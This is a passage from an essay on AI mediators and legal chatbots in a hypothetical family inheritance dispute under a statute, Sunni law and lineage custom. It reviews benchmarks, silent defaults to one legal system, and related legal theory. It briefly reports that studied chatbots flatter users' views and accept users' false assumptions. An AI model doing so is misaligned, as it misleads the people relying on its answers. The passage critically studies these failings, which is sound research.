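Lee and colleagues also scored what the mediators said, using a six-stage theory of how people respond to cultural difference. In the first three stages, people fail to notice the difference, treat it as a threat, or assume that everyone is really the same. In the fourth, acceptance, they recognise the other view as one of several "equally valid alternatives". In the last two, they think within another culture's framework. A mediator succeeds by moving someone from the first three stages to the last three.

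This is a sensible aim for neighbours who disagree about noise or visits, but the son may understand exactly why his mother relies on the statute and still deny that parliament can change a share fixed by God. To score well, the mediator would have to persuade him that the statute is as valid as the Qur'an, which is the point in dispute. He already accepts the four Sunni schools, which recognise one another, as equally valid, but his reasons come from Islamic law and do not extend to the statute.

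The order of the stages is also doubtful when the subject is law. The Shi'ite judge who applied Sunni law without vouching for its correctness was working within a framework he had not accepted as equally valid. The son might do the same if he helped his mother work out her statutory claim.

The researchers' own checks suggest that accepting another view differs from understanding it. They asked people to rate 30 of the mediators' interventions. The main score correlated at 0.64 with ratings of whether the listener would come to see the other view as equally valid, but at 0.37 with ratings of whether the intervention helped the speakers understand each other's positions. The second question is the better one to ask when the parties have binding laws.

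Lee and colleagues warn against using their framework to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric. Developers could guard against this by adding a category for people who understand another group's rules but remain bound by their own.

### Success as agreement

Most of the other tests reward agreement in some form, which critics of the Habermas Machine have objected to in politics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that pursuing consensus can conflict with people's freedom to reason together for themselves. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that friction helps people understand the values behind a disagreement, and that a system which optimises for agreement may remove it. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the Habermas Machine partly because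 they thought it more objective than it was.

Legal pluralism raises another objection, because people can agree to something that one of their laws does not allow. Suppose an evaluator applies the SoCRATES formula to the family's two topics, the savings and the plot. Before mediation, the family is halfway to agreement on the savings (0.5) and has no agreement on the plot (0), so the average is 0.25.

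| Outcome | Score with mediator | Gap closed | Problem under a party's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree on the savings and on selling the plot | 1.0 | 100% | The lineage's rules forbid the sale |
| All four leave the plot to the lineage and fix the widow's inheritance at 55,000 | 1.0 | 100% | The Sunni rules fix it at 30,000 |
| The heirs settle the savings through gifts, and everyone leaves the plot to the elders | 0.5 | 33% | None |

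The third outcome is the only one that respects all three laws, but it gets only a third of the marks. It scores zero on the plot because nobody has chosen an option. A mediator with a gain of 33% may therefore have failed at an easy dispute or handled a hard one correctly. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that consensus omits fairness, satisfaction and the repair of trust. It also omits validity under each party's law.

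Better models will not fix this, because a model that is better at producing agreement will also be better at producing the first two outcomes. Hale and Gratch's experiment had the same bias in its incentives, since human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties settled. A mediator who told the brother that this conversation could not dispose of the plot would have risked her bonus.

### The missing test

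None of these experiments involves disputants who cite rival laws, and no published test of that kind appears to exist. *ProMediConv* comes closest, but all of its cases fall under Chinese law. In the AgentMediation simulations, Chen and colleagues found that parties came closest to consensus when the cause of the dispute was a legal issue, perhaps because there was only one body of law and the mediator could look up an answer. It would be unwise to expect the same result when the parties disagree about which law applies.

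Researchers could build such a test from existing parts. Each simulated party's private instructions would list the concessions its law permits. The son could make gifts but not renegotiate a Qur'anic share, and the brother could describe the custom but not waive it. People qualified in each law would check the instructions and the final agreements. Researchers would score separately whether the parties agreed, whether each understood what the other laws provided, and whether the result was valid under all the laws involved.

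Some of the cases should have no valid settlement among the people present. In those cases, the mediator should say so and identify who else has to take part. It would fail if it produced a signed agreement anyway.

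## Applying one system without saying so

The tests of AI mediators begin after a dispute has started, but a chatbot can influence the family's dispute before then. For instance, the daughter might ask what her share of her father's savings is, and the chatbot might reply "80,000". That is correct under the statute, but the Sunni rules would give her 70,000, and she can't tell from the reply that the answer depends on which law applies.

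### What counts as a silent default

A silent default is an answer that applies one normative system without telling the user there was a choice. It is easy to confuse with other kinds of reply.

| Reply to the daughter | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| "Your share is 80,000." | Silent default to the statute |
| "Your share is 70,000." | Silent default to the Sunni rules |
| "Under the Sunni rules, your share is 105,000." | Factual error |
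| "If the state's statute applies, your share is 80,000." | Announced assumption |
| "You all said you want to follow the Sunni rules, so your share is 70,000." | Considered choice |

Anyone who knows that a son takes twice a daughter's share under the Sunni rules can correct the factual error. Checking the first reply against the statute would reveal no error. An announced assumption may be wrong, but the daughter can see it and object. A considered choice rests on a reason that applies to this family.

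A legal aid office might have good reasons to build a chatbot that applies only state law, but a user who isn't told this would assume its answer is the only one.

Many tests of legal chatbots measure errors instead. *CrossLex* (2026), a set of questions on the laws of China, California and Germany, includes wrong options that confuse jurisdictions or swap their rules. Each question has one correct answer, so a model that gives the German rule for a Californian divorce is wrong. A model can silently default to one legal system only where the question leaves the choice of law open.

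In an example from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a tenant writes that the landlord will not repair the heating, but doesn't say where the home is. One sample answer gives a single deadline as if it applied everywhere. The preferred answer says that deadlines and remedies "depend on your jurisdiction, lease, notice date, and forum". The paper also marks down a flat refusal to discuss housing law, because the tenant still needs help.

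*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a similar problem in court. An American judge, Kevin Newsom, used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The paper warns that a model's answer to such a question can present one contestable view as fact (which it calls normative smuggling), hide rival readings, and replace the reasoning by which a court justifies its decision. Giving the family only the figure "80,000" could have all of these effects, because the figure looks like the result of arithmetic.

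### Which country's law chatbots assume

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on legal defaults. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on taxes, work, health care and other public matters, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", without naming a country. They gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones.

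They repeated this under three conditions. In one they added no instructions, in another they told the model to be helpful and concise, and in the third they told it to give only one answer. That produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written them, recorded whose rules each answer used. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first annotator on 125.

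The table combines all seven models for two of the conditions.

| Language and instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries compared | General principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Chinese, none | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
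| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

The developer's nationality mattered much less than the language of the question. Without instructions, the American models used Chinese rules in 42.9% of their answers to Chinese prompts and American rules in 0.8%. In every condition, all seven models used Chinese rules more often when prompted in Chinese and American rules more often when prompted in English. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Without instructions, the American models' use of Chinese rules was 42.5 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English, with a 95% interval from 17 to 65.

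These figures may overstate how often answers applied American law without saying so. The annotator applied the label "US" both to answers that named the United States, which may have been stating their assumption, and to answers that only referred to an American agency such as the IRS. The rate of silent defaults to American law in that condition was therefore at most 74.5%, and may have been well below that.

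The prompts were also unlike most people's questions because they were bare noun phrases, whereas a real user might mention a city or answer a follow-up question. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script gave the models a clue about the place.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on real questions that people had asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025, with another model judging the answers. A default American perspective was one of the four most common failures, along with flattery of the user's views, encouragement to rely too much on the chatbot, and poor handling of vulnerable people. Letting the models search the web did not consistently help. The study used only English questions, so it can't confirm Wang and Suresh's result for Chinese, but it suggests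 that their result for English is not just a product of artificial prompts.

If the language of a question works as a signal in other languages too, the family could get conflicting advice from the same product. The widow might ask in English and learn about a statute, while her son asks in Arabic and learns about Qur'anic shares. Each could then tell the other that a neutral machine had confirmed their view. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and an earlier study of culture, cited in *IslamicMMLU* (discussed next), found that models kept to Western norms even when people wrote in Arabic.

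### Which school of Islamic law models prefer

A model can also default to one school of law within a religion. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic about the Qur'an, hadith and Islamic law. For 800 of the questions, all four options were correct, because each gave the ruling of a different Sunni school. In one question, about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian, the marriage is valid under the Hanafi option and invalid under the other three, which are each worded differently.

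A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash came close. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32–33% of the time. A Maliki user who got Hanbali answers might follow rulings that his own school rejects.

Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether such preferences could be due to chance. For each school, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected number of choices and divides by the expected number, then adds up the results. Because they tested 26 models, they set a strict threshold, which works out at about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it, with a score of 16.06.

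That cannot be right if GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions:

- 35.6% of 800 is about 285 Hanbali choices, compared with an expected 200.
- The Hanbali choices alone add 85² ÷ 200, or about 36, to the score.
- The other 515 choices add at least 12 more, even if they were spread evenly over the other three schools.
- The total is at least 48, more than three times the threshold.

A school chosen 32% of the time would score at least 21 and also pass the threshold. GPT-5.1's preference would miss it only if the model gave fewer than about 250 usable answers. That is unlikely, since it scored 81.5% on the other questions about Islamic law in the same format. Either a percentage or the claim about significance is probably wrong. If the percentages are correct, more models have a real preference than the paper reports.

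The test has three other weaknesses as evidence of silent defaults. The instructions told each model to pick "the correct answer" and reply with one letter, so it had no way to say that the schools disagree. The options can also differ more in wording than in substance. A model that believed the woman's marriage was invalid could pick the answer of any of three schools, so its choice would barely show which school it favoured. Finally, an even split overall could result from a strong preference for the Hanafi school on marriage and against it on prayer.

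Abdelaal and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be more balanced, but the correlation was moderate and there were some clear exceptions, so it would be risky to expect better models to lose their preferences without anyone working on it.

### Naming the law and still getting it wrong

An assistant that names the system it is applying may still misstate the rules. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions, mostly on worship, with an answer from each of the four Sunni schools in English and Arabic. The researchers told the models which school to follow, so the results show how much the models knew about each school, not which school they would apply by default.

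GPT-4o gave fully correct answers in English 56% of the time for the Hanafi school but only 37% for the Maliki school. Atif and colleagues say the other leading models did not show this gap, but their figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash are similar, at 50% and 34%. GPT-4o's average fell from 46% in English to 28% in Arabic, although the questions came from an Arabic encyclopedia.

They also tried to get models to decline to answer when unsure, with a prompt warning that a wrong answer could send someone to jail. On a small sample of Arabic questions, Gemini declined 90% of the time and was wrong 1% of the time. In English, GPT-4o answered every question despite the basic version of the same warning, and got about 45% wrong. A warning is therefore an unreliable way to get a model to answer "I don't know which school applies to you".

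*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) contains harder questions on contracts, family law and property. An expert drew them from 38 legal texts from seven schools, written over 1,200 years. The researchers tested nine models on 718 items and used another model as the main judge. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% of answers fully correct, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with 30.96%. The models declined to answer in fewer than 4% of cases.

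The researchers also report that GPT-5 "hallucinated" in 21.25% of cases. They count every wrong answer as a hallucination, along with partly correct answers that contain invented details, so the figure can include simple errors such as confusing two jurists.

GPT-5 explained the reason behind a rule correctly 78% of the time, but listed the exact conditions for a contract correctly only 47% of the time. A persuasive explanation of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the model has stated the rule correctly. If the son showed his mother an eloquent explanation of why the Qur'an fixes inheritance shares, she would still need to check the figures.

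Elmahjub and colleagues also included 51 questions with a false assumption. One wrongly states that a marriage needs four male witnesses, then asks what happens if only three are present. After seeing examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51 assumptions, GPT-5 accepted 9, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. The abstract says that six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false assumptions, but the detailed results show five.

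Users can also create a default by how they phrase a question. Suppose the widow writes, "Since the law gives me a third, how do I claim it?" Her assumption is true under the statute, so it differs from those in the test. But a model whose answers rarely challenge users' assumptions will probably help her claim a third without mentioning any other law. It will probably do the same for her son if he asks how to pay her an eighth.

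These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer factual errors about Islamic law. But better accuracy alone would not ensure that the daughter learns her question has more than one answer.

### Why models have defaults

Training text is one likely cause. Wang and Suresh note that English web pages about income tax or labour unions often discuss American institutions, so a model trained on English text will tend to add American details. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training text was in languages other than English. Models may link Chinese legal terms to mainland institutions in the same way. Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did better on Hanafi law because more Hanafi material is online.

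*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. Its test contains over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. Translating a question into English lowered the average accuracy of four leading commercial models by about 2 points if the answer was the same everywhere, but by about 5 points if it varied by region. The original language may have helped the models work out which region the question was about. Translation could also have removed other information, and the test does not show where in training any association between language and region arose.

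Preference training, in which human ratings shape a model's answers, is another possible cause. Wang and Suresh cite audits that found models' opinions closest to those of people in the United States and parts of Western Europe. But if American raters had taught models to prefer American law in general, the American models should have applied it to Chinese prompts too, and they almost never did. Raters may still have strengthened the models' default to American law for English prompts.

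Wang and Suresh directly tested only one cause, the pressure to give a single answer, by changing the instructions while keeping the questions the same. The share of answers that used one country's rules rose from 37% to 76% for the American models and from 44% to 72% for the Chinese ones. In English, pressure greatly increased the use of American law, but in Chinese it hardly changed the use of Chinese law, because general answers replaced most of those that had compared countries. Pressure can therefore explain why a model commits to one system, but not which system it picks.

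Companies might also add hidden instructions about a user's location, but this cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared in three of the models that Wang and Suresh ran on their own equipment, where no company could add instructions.

Ahmad adds that a chatbot with a memory may keep answering from the same tradition because it adapts to a user's past questions or apparent beliefs. He presents this as a risk and reports no measurements. If it happened in the family, the son's chatbot would become less likely to mention the statute the longer he used it.

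| Possible cause | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Defaults follow the language of the question | Plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the text |
| Preference training | Models' opinions resemble American and Western European ones | Weak for legal defaults |
| Pressure for one answer | More single-country answers when researchers changed the instructions | Directly tested |
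| Hidden instructions from companies | Companies could add them | Cannot explain the models the researchers ran themselves |
| Personalisation | An argument about how such products work | Untested |

### Law that few people have written down

A model is more likely to leave out the brother's law than the others. Its training data may include thousands of inheritance statutes and many books on Islamic law but nothing about his lineage. It cannot offer the lineage's rule as an alternative if it has no information about it, so even a developer who tells the model to list every relevant system may get a list that omits the brother's.

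Having only a little text about a custom can be nearly as harmful as having none. If the only source is a colonial handbook, the model may repeat a version of the custom that the community no longer follows. The brother could then have to correct a confident account of his own family's law.

Some Indigenous communities also restrict who may tell or hear parts of their law, or when. Such law may be missing from the training text because its holders chose to keep it out. Collecting more text is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a model's knowledge of Maliki contracts, but collecting restricted law could violate that law.

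No published test seems to measure how well language models know Indigenous or customary law, or how often they leave it out. The nearest substitute is a study by Romanou and colleagues, which compares widely documented regional knowledge, such as major historical events, with knowledge that survives mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional terms. The four leading commercial models averaged about 84% on widely documented knowledge and 69% on local knowledge, a gap of 14.5 points. Their accuracy on local knowledge fell to about 61% when the researchers asked in English.

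The gap for unwritten law is probably larger. Romanou and colleagues took their questions from exams and licensing tests, so someone had already written the answers down. A model could also score 25% by guessing among the four options, while the brother's rule would not appear as an option. But folk practices and musical instruments are not law, so nobody can convert these percentages into an error rate for customary law.

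Everyday speech creates a further difficulty. *Towards Model as a Library* (2026) reports that models adapted to the BBC's form of West African Pidgin scored between 76 and 83 on a measure of how closely their output matched a reference text, but only about 54 on everyday community speech. The finding is about language, but it is relevant to mediation because elders who explain a custom are more likely to use everyday speech than the language of a news broadcast.

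### The argument from epistemic injustice

Wang and Suresh connect legal defaults with epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. Fricker described two main kinds. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to make their experience understood because the shared vocabulary lacks the concepts they need. Ahmad raises the same concern about Islamic chatbots, asking whose knowledge they include and whose they exclude.

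Applied to the brother, the argument has five steps:

1. The brother and the elders know things about the lineage's law that outsiders do not.
2. Discounting what people know without a good reason wrongs them.
3. If a chatbot answers only from the statute, the family will tend to treat the statute as the normal answer and the lineage's law as an exception that the brother has to prove.
4. The chatbot leaves his law out because its training text contained little about it, which is no evidence that he is wrong.
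5. So the silent default wrongs the brother and the elders as knowers, whoever ends up with the plot.

The argument requires only that the others hear what the brother knows before they decide how far to believe him. He doesn't have to be right about everything, so the argument still holds if he is overstating the custom, which the widow might suspect and give as her reason for rejecting the first step.

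The third step is a claim about how people react, and there is little evidence for it. Wang and Suresh measured what models wrote and say they did not measure whether users trusted it or acted on it. A family that already respects its elders might ignore the chatbot.

A critic could also object that Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice does not fit, because it needs a prejudiced listener and a model may have no attitude towards the brother at all. Hermeneutical injustice fits better. A man could farm the plot for life but never own it, and if the chatbot can discuss it only in terms of "owner", "estate" and "heir", the brother has to describe this arrangement as a peculiar kind of ownership. The developers are also a more plausible target for blame than the model, because they can discover this gap and address it.

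The argument is weaker when the silent default favours a law other than the state's. If an Islamic chatbot tells the widow that she gets an eighth without mentioning the statute, she may lose 50,000, which is a serious harm. But lawyers and courts will still take her law seriously, while the brother may have nowhere else to go where people treat his law as law.

### Is some default unavoidable?

One objection is that every answer has to use some legal vocabulary, and an assistant that asked ten questions before replying would be useless. Wang and Suresh accept that frequent requests for clarification are a burden, especially for newcomers who don't know the local legal terms, and that long comparisons are hard to read.

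The objection shows that an assistant often needs a default, but the assistant can still name the law it is applying, and "under the state's statute" adds only four words. Without instructions, the models in Wang and Suresh's study also often left the question open, avoiding a commitment to one country in about 72% of their English answers and 48% of their Chinese ones.

Part of the objection still holds, because an assistant can announce only the choices it recognises. For example, it may tell a user "this depends on your country" when the answer also depends on religion or lineage. Even a list of alternatives is incomplete. Developers can therefore reduce silent defaults, but they cannot promise to remove all of them.

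### Is state law the right default because it is enforced?

Another objection is that state law should be the default because courts enforce it. If a chatbot omits the statute out of respect for other traditions and tells the daughter only about the Sunni rules, she may give up savings that a court would have awarded her.

This is a good reason to tell her about the statute, and one she could understand, so the chatbot can give it to her by saying, "A court here would probably apply the statute, which gives you 80,000." She would learn from this what a court would probably do, but not what her religion requires or whether her father owned the plot.

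Which law is enforced also depends on the place. Wang and Suresh cite a report that Canadian accountants had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. Those rules were state law, but no government enforced them on the people getting the advice. An assistant that doesn't know where the family lives cannot justify its choice of law by saying that courts enforce it. In the Philippines, the state would enforce the Islamic shares for a Muslim's estate, so "state law" would not mean the statute that gives everyone a third.

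The objection is strongest when the assistant knows the country and the user faces a deadline. A widow with a week left to file a claim needs to hear about the court first. Even then, naming the law that sets the deadline takes only a few words and helps her find the right court.

### The comparison nobody has made

Wang and Suresh compared one state's law with another's, and none of their 60 prompts concerned inheritance or religious or customary law. Abdelaal and colleagues compared four schools that accept one another as valid. Neither study tested what a model does when a statute competes with a religious rule or a custom, and their results may not apply there. A model might readily compare countries' laws, because many web pages do, but never mention a lineage's customs.

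Elmahjub and colleagues describe MizanQA, a Moroccan set of about 1,700 exam questions that combines Islamic, civil and customary elements. Morocco's legal system has already combined these elements, so the questions presumably test knowledge of the result, whereas the family disagrees about which system should prevail.

Researchers could start by asking the daughter's question with no context, then add the country, her father's religion and the lineage's claim to the plot, one at a time, repeating each version in several languages. For every answer, they would record which system it used and, separately, whether it stated this. Wang and Suresh could not distinguish the two because they used a single label.

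They should also vary the names. If a model answered 80,000 to a woman called Anna and 70,000 to a woman called Fatima, with everything else the same, it would no longer be applying one law to everyone, but it would be guessing a person's religion from her name and assigning her a law she had not chosen. The European Court of Human Rights objected to something similar in *Molla Sali*, where Greece had applied Islamic law to a man who had chosen the civil code for his will.

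## Consent, pressure and who may speak for a law

An assistant can ask the daughter which law she follows instead of guessing from her name. But if she replies that she will take 70,000, as the Sunni rules provide, her message may not show why. She may share her brother's faith, fear what her family will do if she asks for more, or not know that the statute would give her 80,000.

### When agreement counts

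Her agreement to follow a religious or customary rule should count if it meets four conditions:

- She knows what the rule gives her and what the other laws would give her.
- She has a real alternative, meaning that she could refuse and still have a home and enough to live on.
- Nobody has threatened to harm her if she refuses.
- She can change her mind until the settlement becomes final, and she knows how.

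The parties need to know what they would receive under each law before they choose one. If the son asks, "Shall we follow Islamic law?" and his sister says yes before anyone has worked out the shares, she has accepted a method without knowing what it will cost her. Her agreement means more if she has already seen her share under both laws.

Threats are harder to define. Her brother is threatening her if he says he will lock her out of the house, but only telling her how he feels if he says he will be disappointed. Her relatives might instead stop speaking to her if she refused. They are free to choose their company, but if she lives with them and has no income, she could not realistically refuse. The condition about alternatives therefore covers some pressure that involves no threat.

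A right to withdraw from a settlement can't last forever, because the other parties need to know when they can spend the money. The settlement could give everyone 30 days to change their minds and allow later challenges only for deception or pressure.

The same conditions apply to someone who chooses state law. The daughter might demand 80,000 only because her mother has threatened her. An assistant that questioned her choice if she chose the Sunni rules, but not if she chose the statute, would be assuming that anyone free to choose would choose the statute.

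| Why she accepts 70,000 | Condition that fails | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Faith, knowing about the 80,000 | None, if she could safely refuse | Accept her decision |
| Fear of her family | Freedom from threats, a real alternative, or both | Pause the joint talks and help her reach a person |
| Ignorance of the 80,000 | Information | Explain both laws and let her decide again |

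Her motives may be mixed. A useful test is whether she would still accept 70,000 if she knew about the 80,000 and nobody could punish her for claiming it. A believer who is also a little afraid of her brother might still accept. But nobody else can tell whether she would, and she may not be sure herself.

The family could pay 80,000 into an account that only she controls and let her decide whether to give her brother 10,000. But a frightened woman might hand over the money anyway, and a devout woman might not want to hold money she believes is his. The arrangement is worth offering, but nobody should insist on it.

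### Okin and her critics

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin doubted that a woman's acceptance of her community's rules shows much. Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a talk from 2001, described a conflict between women's equality and special rights for cultural groups, especially the right to run their own family law. Her argument has four steps:

1. Family law determines who can leave a marriage and on what terms.
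2. As the economist Albert Hirschman argued, people who can leave easily have more influence while they stay.
3. A law that makes divorce easy for husbands and hard for wives therefore weakens wives in everyday decisions, even in marriages that last.
4. So a state that lets a group keep such a law gives some of its members power over others.

Okin's main example was an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Muslims who objected to the court's interpreting their law protested, and in 1986 parliament passed a statute that Okin described as ending divorced Muslim women's right to support. Her description was too bleak, because in *Danial Latifi v. Union of India*, decided a month before her talk, the Supreme Court read the statute as requiring a husband to make fair provision for his former wife's future.

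Okin accepted that cultural and religious freedom matters a great deal to members of minorities, including women. But she thought a group seeking official recognition should first have to make its marriage and divorce law equal for women and men. She also wanted the group's women to be consulted, so that elders and men did not speak for everyone.

Some women in such groups have no complaints. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin argued that older women may defend the rules because their standing depends on having followed them and on teaching them to the young. She therefore wanted independent discussions with younger women. But she wrote that women in one strict branch of Judaism would be "seriously deluded" to think they had equal dignity with men.

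Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, called it patronising to treat women who reject feminism as victims of indoctrination. He gave the example of Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. But he conceded that people are often brainwashed. He wanted outsiders to consider women's accounts of themselves critically, without substituting their own.

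Volpp (2001), in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, objected to the comparison between cultures, arguing that Americans blame an immigrant man's culture when he attacks his wife but blame the man himself if he belongs to the majority. She cited a 1998 survey in which 31% of American women said a husband or boyfriend had abused them. A daughter in a secular family can also give up money because she is afraid of her brother, though no one would attribute that to multiculturalism.

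Volpp also discusses Lata Mani's research on *sati*, the burning of Hindu widows, in colonial India. Officials attributed the practice to religious devotion, but the widows whose words survive spoke of having nothing to live on. The daughter might likewise quote the Qur'an when her real reason is that her brother pays her rent. An assistant that recorded her decision as "religious" would miss that she might decide differently if she didn't depend on him for rent.

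Another disagreement concerns the right to leave. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, but gives multiculturalism priority. According to Parekh, Kukathas asks communities to let dissenters leave. Okin's use of Hirschman suggests that this may not be enough, because the right to leave gives a daughter little influence if she would lose her home and relatives by using it.

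In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory*, Khader (2017) describes the opposite worry, that if it is imperialist to say other women lack power, nobody can object to their oppression. The four conditions avoid some of this difficulty because they concern what the daughter knows and what would happen if she refused. An assistant can ask about both without judging whether her faith is good for her. A mediator can also use Okin's advice to hear women separately, but not Okin's remark about delusion, because nothing the daughter said could count against it.

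### Grillo on the dangers of mediation

Trina Grillo, an American law professor and mediator, thought the process of mediation could harm women even when nobody appealed to religion or custom. In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), she criticised courts that required separating parents to mediate. Supporters had promoted mediation as informal and free of coercion, according to *Grillo's Rigorous Path to Intentional, Mindful Mediation* (2021), an article on her influence.

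Grillo objected that a woman whom a court sends to mediation has not chosen it and often has to speak in the way the mediator prefers. Mediators tended to steer people away from the past, blame and anger, which can leave someone with a real grievance unable to express it. A woman who highly values her relationships may also give up too much to keep them, while the mediator sees only two reasonable people reaching agreement.

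Suppose the daughter writes, "I gave up my job to nurse him, and you never came." If an assistant rewrites this as "You would both like to feel appreciated", it replaces a possible claim on the estate with a statement about feelings. The rewrite would probably score higher than her own words on tests that measure how well a mediator reduces negative emotion.

Grillo mainly criticised compulsory mediation, and people can close a chatbot whenever they like. But if the son adds his sister to a family conversation, she may feel that leaving would be an insult. The assistant can reduce the pressure by asking each person privately whether they want to take part, and telling the others only whether the talks will go ahead.

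### The 2018 review of sharia councils

People in Britain have long argued about consent and religious bodies. A sharia council is a voluntary group of Islamic scholars who advise Muslims, mostly on religious marriage and divorce. Its decisions have no legal force. The Home Office's *Independent review into the application of sharia law in England and Wales* (2018) examined whether the councils discriminated against women. Mona Siddiqui, a professor of Islamic studies, chaired the review panel, which included a retired judge and two family lawyers. Two imams advised it.

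Estimates of the number of councils ranged from 30 to 85. More than 90% of the people who used them were women seeking a religious divorce. A Muslim husband can usually divorce his wife by declaration, but to divorce him she needs either his consent, in a procedure called *khula*, or a jurist's ruling, called *faskh*.

The panel heard of problems with each of the four conditions:

- Some couples did not know that an Islamic ceremony alone had no legal effect, and some women believed that a religious divorce was all they needed.
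- Women without a civil marriage could not get a civil divorce, and others could not afford one after cuts to legal aid.
- One council asked a victim of forced marriage to attend at the same time as her family.
- The panel feared that a woman who accepted religious arbitration would think the award bound her and never challenge it in court.

Wives also made financial concessions to obtain a *khula*, such as returning the *mahr*, the payment a husband promises at marriage. But the panel found that councils granted a divorce in nearly every case where a woman sought one. Some councils reported violence to the police, and many treated a civil divorce as sufficient grounds for a religious one.

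This evidence shows that bad practice existed but not how common it was. The panel heard from eight women who had used councils but did not watch any council take evidence or reach a decision. Few women with bad experiences would come forward, and several women's organisations boycotted the inquiry. The panel admitted it had little direct evidence of bad practice, although every council it visited acknowledged that such practice occurred.

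The panel's findings on mediation are the most relevant to an AI system. Councils said they mediated, but they usually offered counselling aimed at reconciliation. Only one of the mediators had mainstream training, and the panel found no standard checks for violence or outside pressure. An assistant that called itself a mediator without making such checks would deserve the same criticism.

The panel made three main recommendations. It wanted to penalise anyone who conducted an Islamic wedding without ensuring that the couple also had a civil marriage. It called for campaigns to tell women about their rights. A majority also wanted the state to set up a body to write a code of practice, under which councils would regulate themselves. The code would require councils to send disputes about money and children to the family courts.

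One panel member dissented from the proposal for a code, arguing that state-backed regulation would make councils look like a parallel legal system. The government agreed, saying that regulating councils would "confer upon them legitimacy as alternative forms of dispute resolution" (Hansard, 2018). The majority had foreseen this objection but thought the women using councils needed protection in the meantime.

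Critics disagreed about what protection meant. An open letter from women's rights campaigners, printed with the review, complained that imams were advising an inquiry into religious authorities and called for a judge-led human rights investigation instead. Over 100 Muslim women defended the panel in another letter, organised by Muslim Women's Network UK. They criticised both conservatives who denied any discrimination and activists who considered every religious practice discriminatory, and warned that closing the councils would drive religious divorce underground.

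Southall Black Sisters' *The Independent Review on Sharia* (2018) objected that the government had rejected regulation but left sharia councils in a "no-man's land", which is a fair description of their position. When an MP asked in 2026 whether the government would count the councils, the minister replied that sharia has no jurisdiction in England and Wales (Parallel Parliament, *Legal Systems*, 2026). This is legally correct but of little help to a woman who believes that only a council can end her marriage.

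The recommendation on weddings has progressed further. *Five suggestions on wedding law reform* (Sandberg, 2026) explains that the government has consulted on regulating the person who conducts a wedding instead of the building. That could bring more religious ceremonies within the law. *Fears British Muslim women will be misled about marriage reforms* (Shehadi, 2026) reports campaigners' concern that false information online could leave women with less legal protection. A chatbot that described the proposals as current law could add to this risk by telling a widow that her religious ceremony had made her a legal wife.

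### Santa Clara Pueblo and self-government

Okin would withhold recognition from a group until it treated women equally. The opposing view is that a people should decide its own rules, even if outsiders think those rules are bad. The leading case is the United States Supreme Court's decision in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), which concerned rights over land and a home.

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a self-governing Native American people in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. A 1939 ordinance gave membership to the children of men who married outside the Pueblo, but not to the children of women who did. Her children had grown up there, but as non-members they could not vote in its elections, had no right to remain if she died, and could not inherit her home or her interest in the communal land.

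After failing to persuade the Pueblo to change the rule, Martinez and one of her daughters sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribal governments to give people equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court held that the Pueblo was immune from the suit and that Congress had let federal courts enforce the Act only through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging detention. Complaints that did not involve detention belonged in tribal institutions, so the Court did not decide whether the rule violated equal protection. Justice Marshall reasoned that federal rulings on such matters could damage a tribe's ability to survive as a distinct people. Justice White, dissenting, pointed out that a person might have to complain to the same body that had violated her rights.

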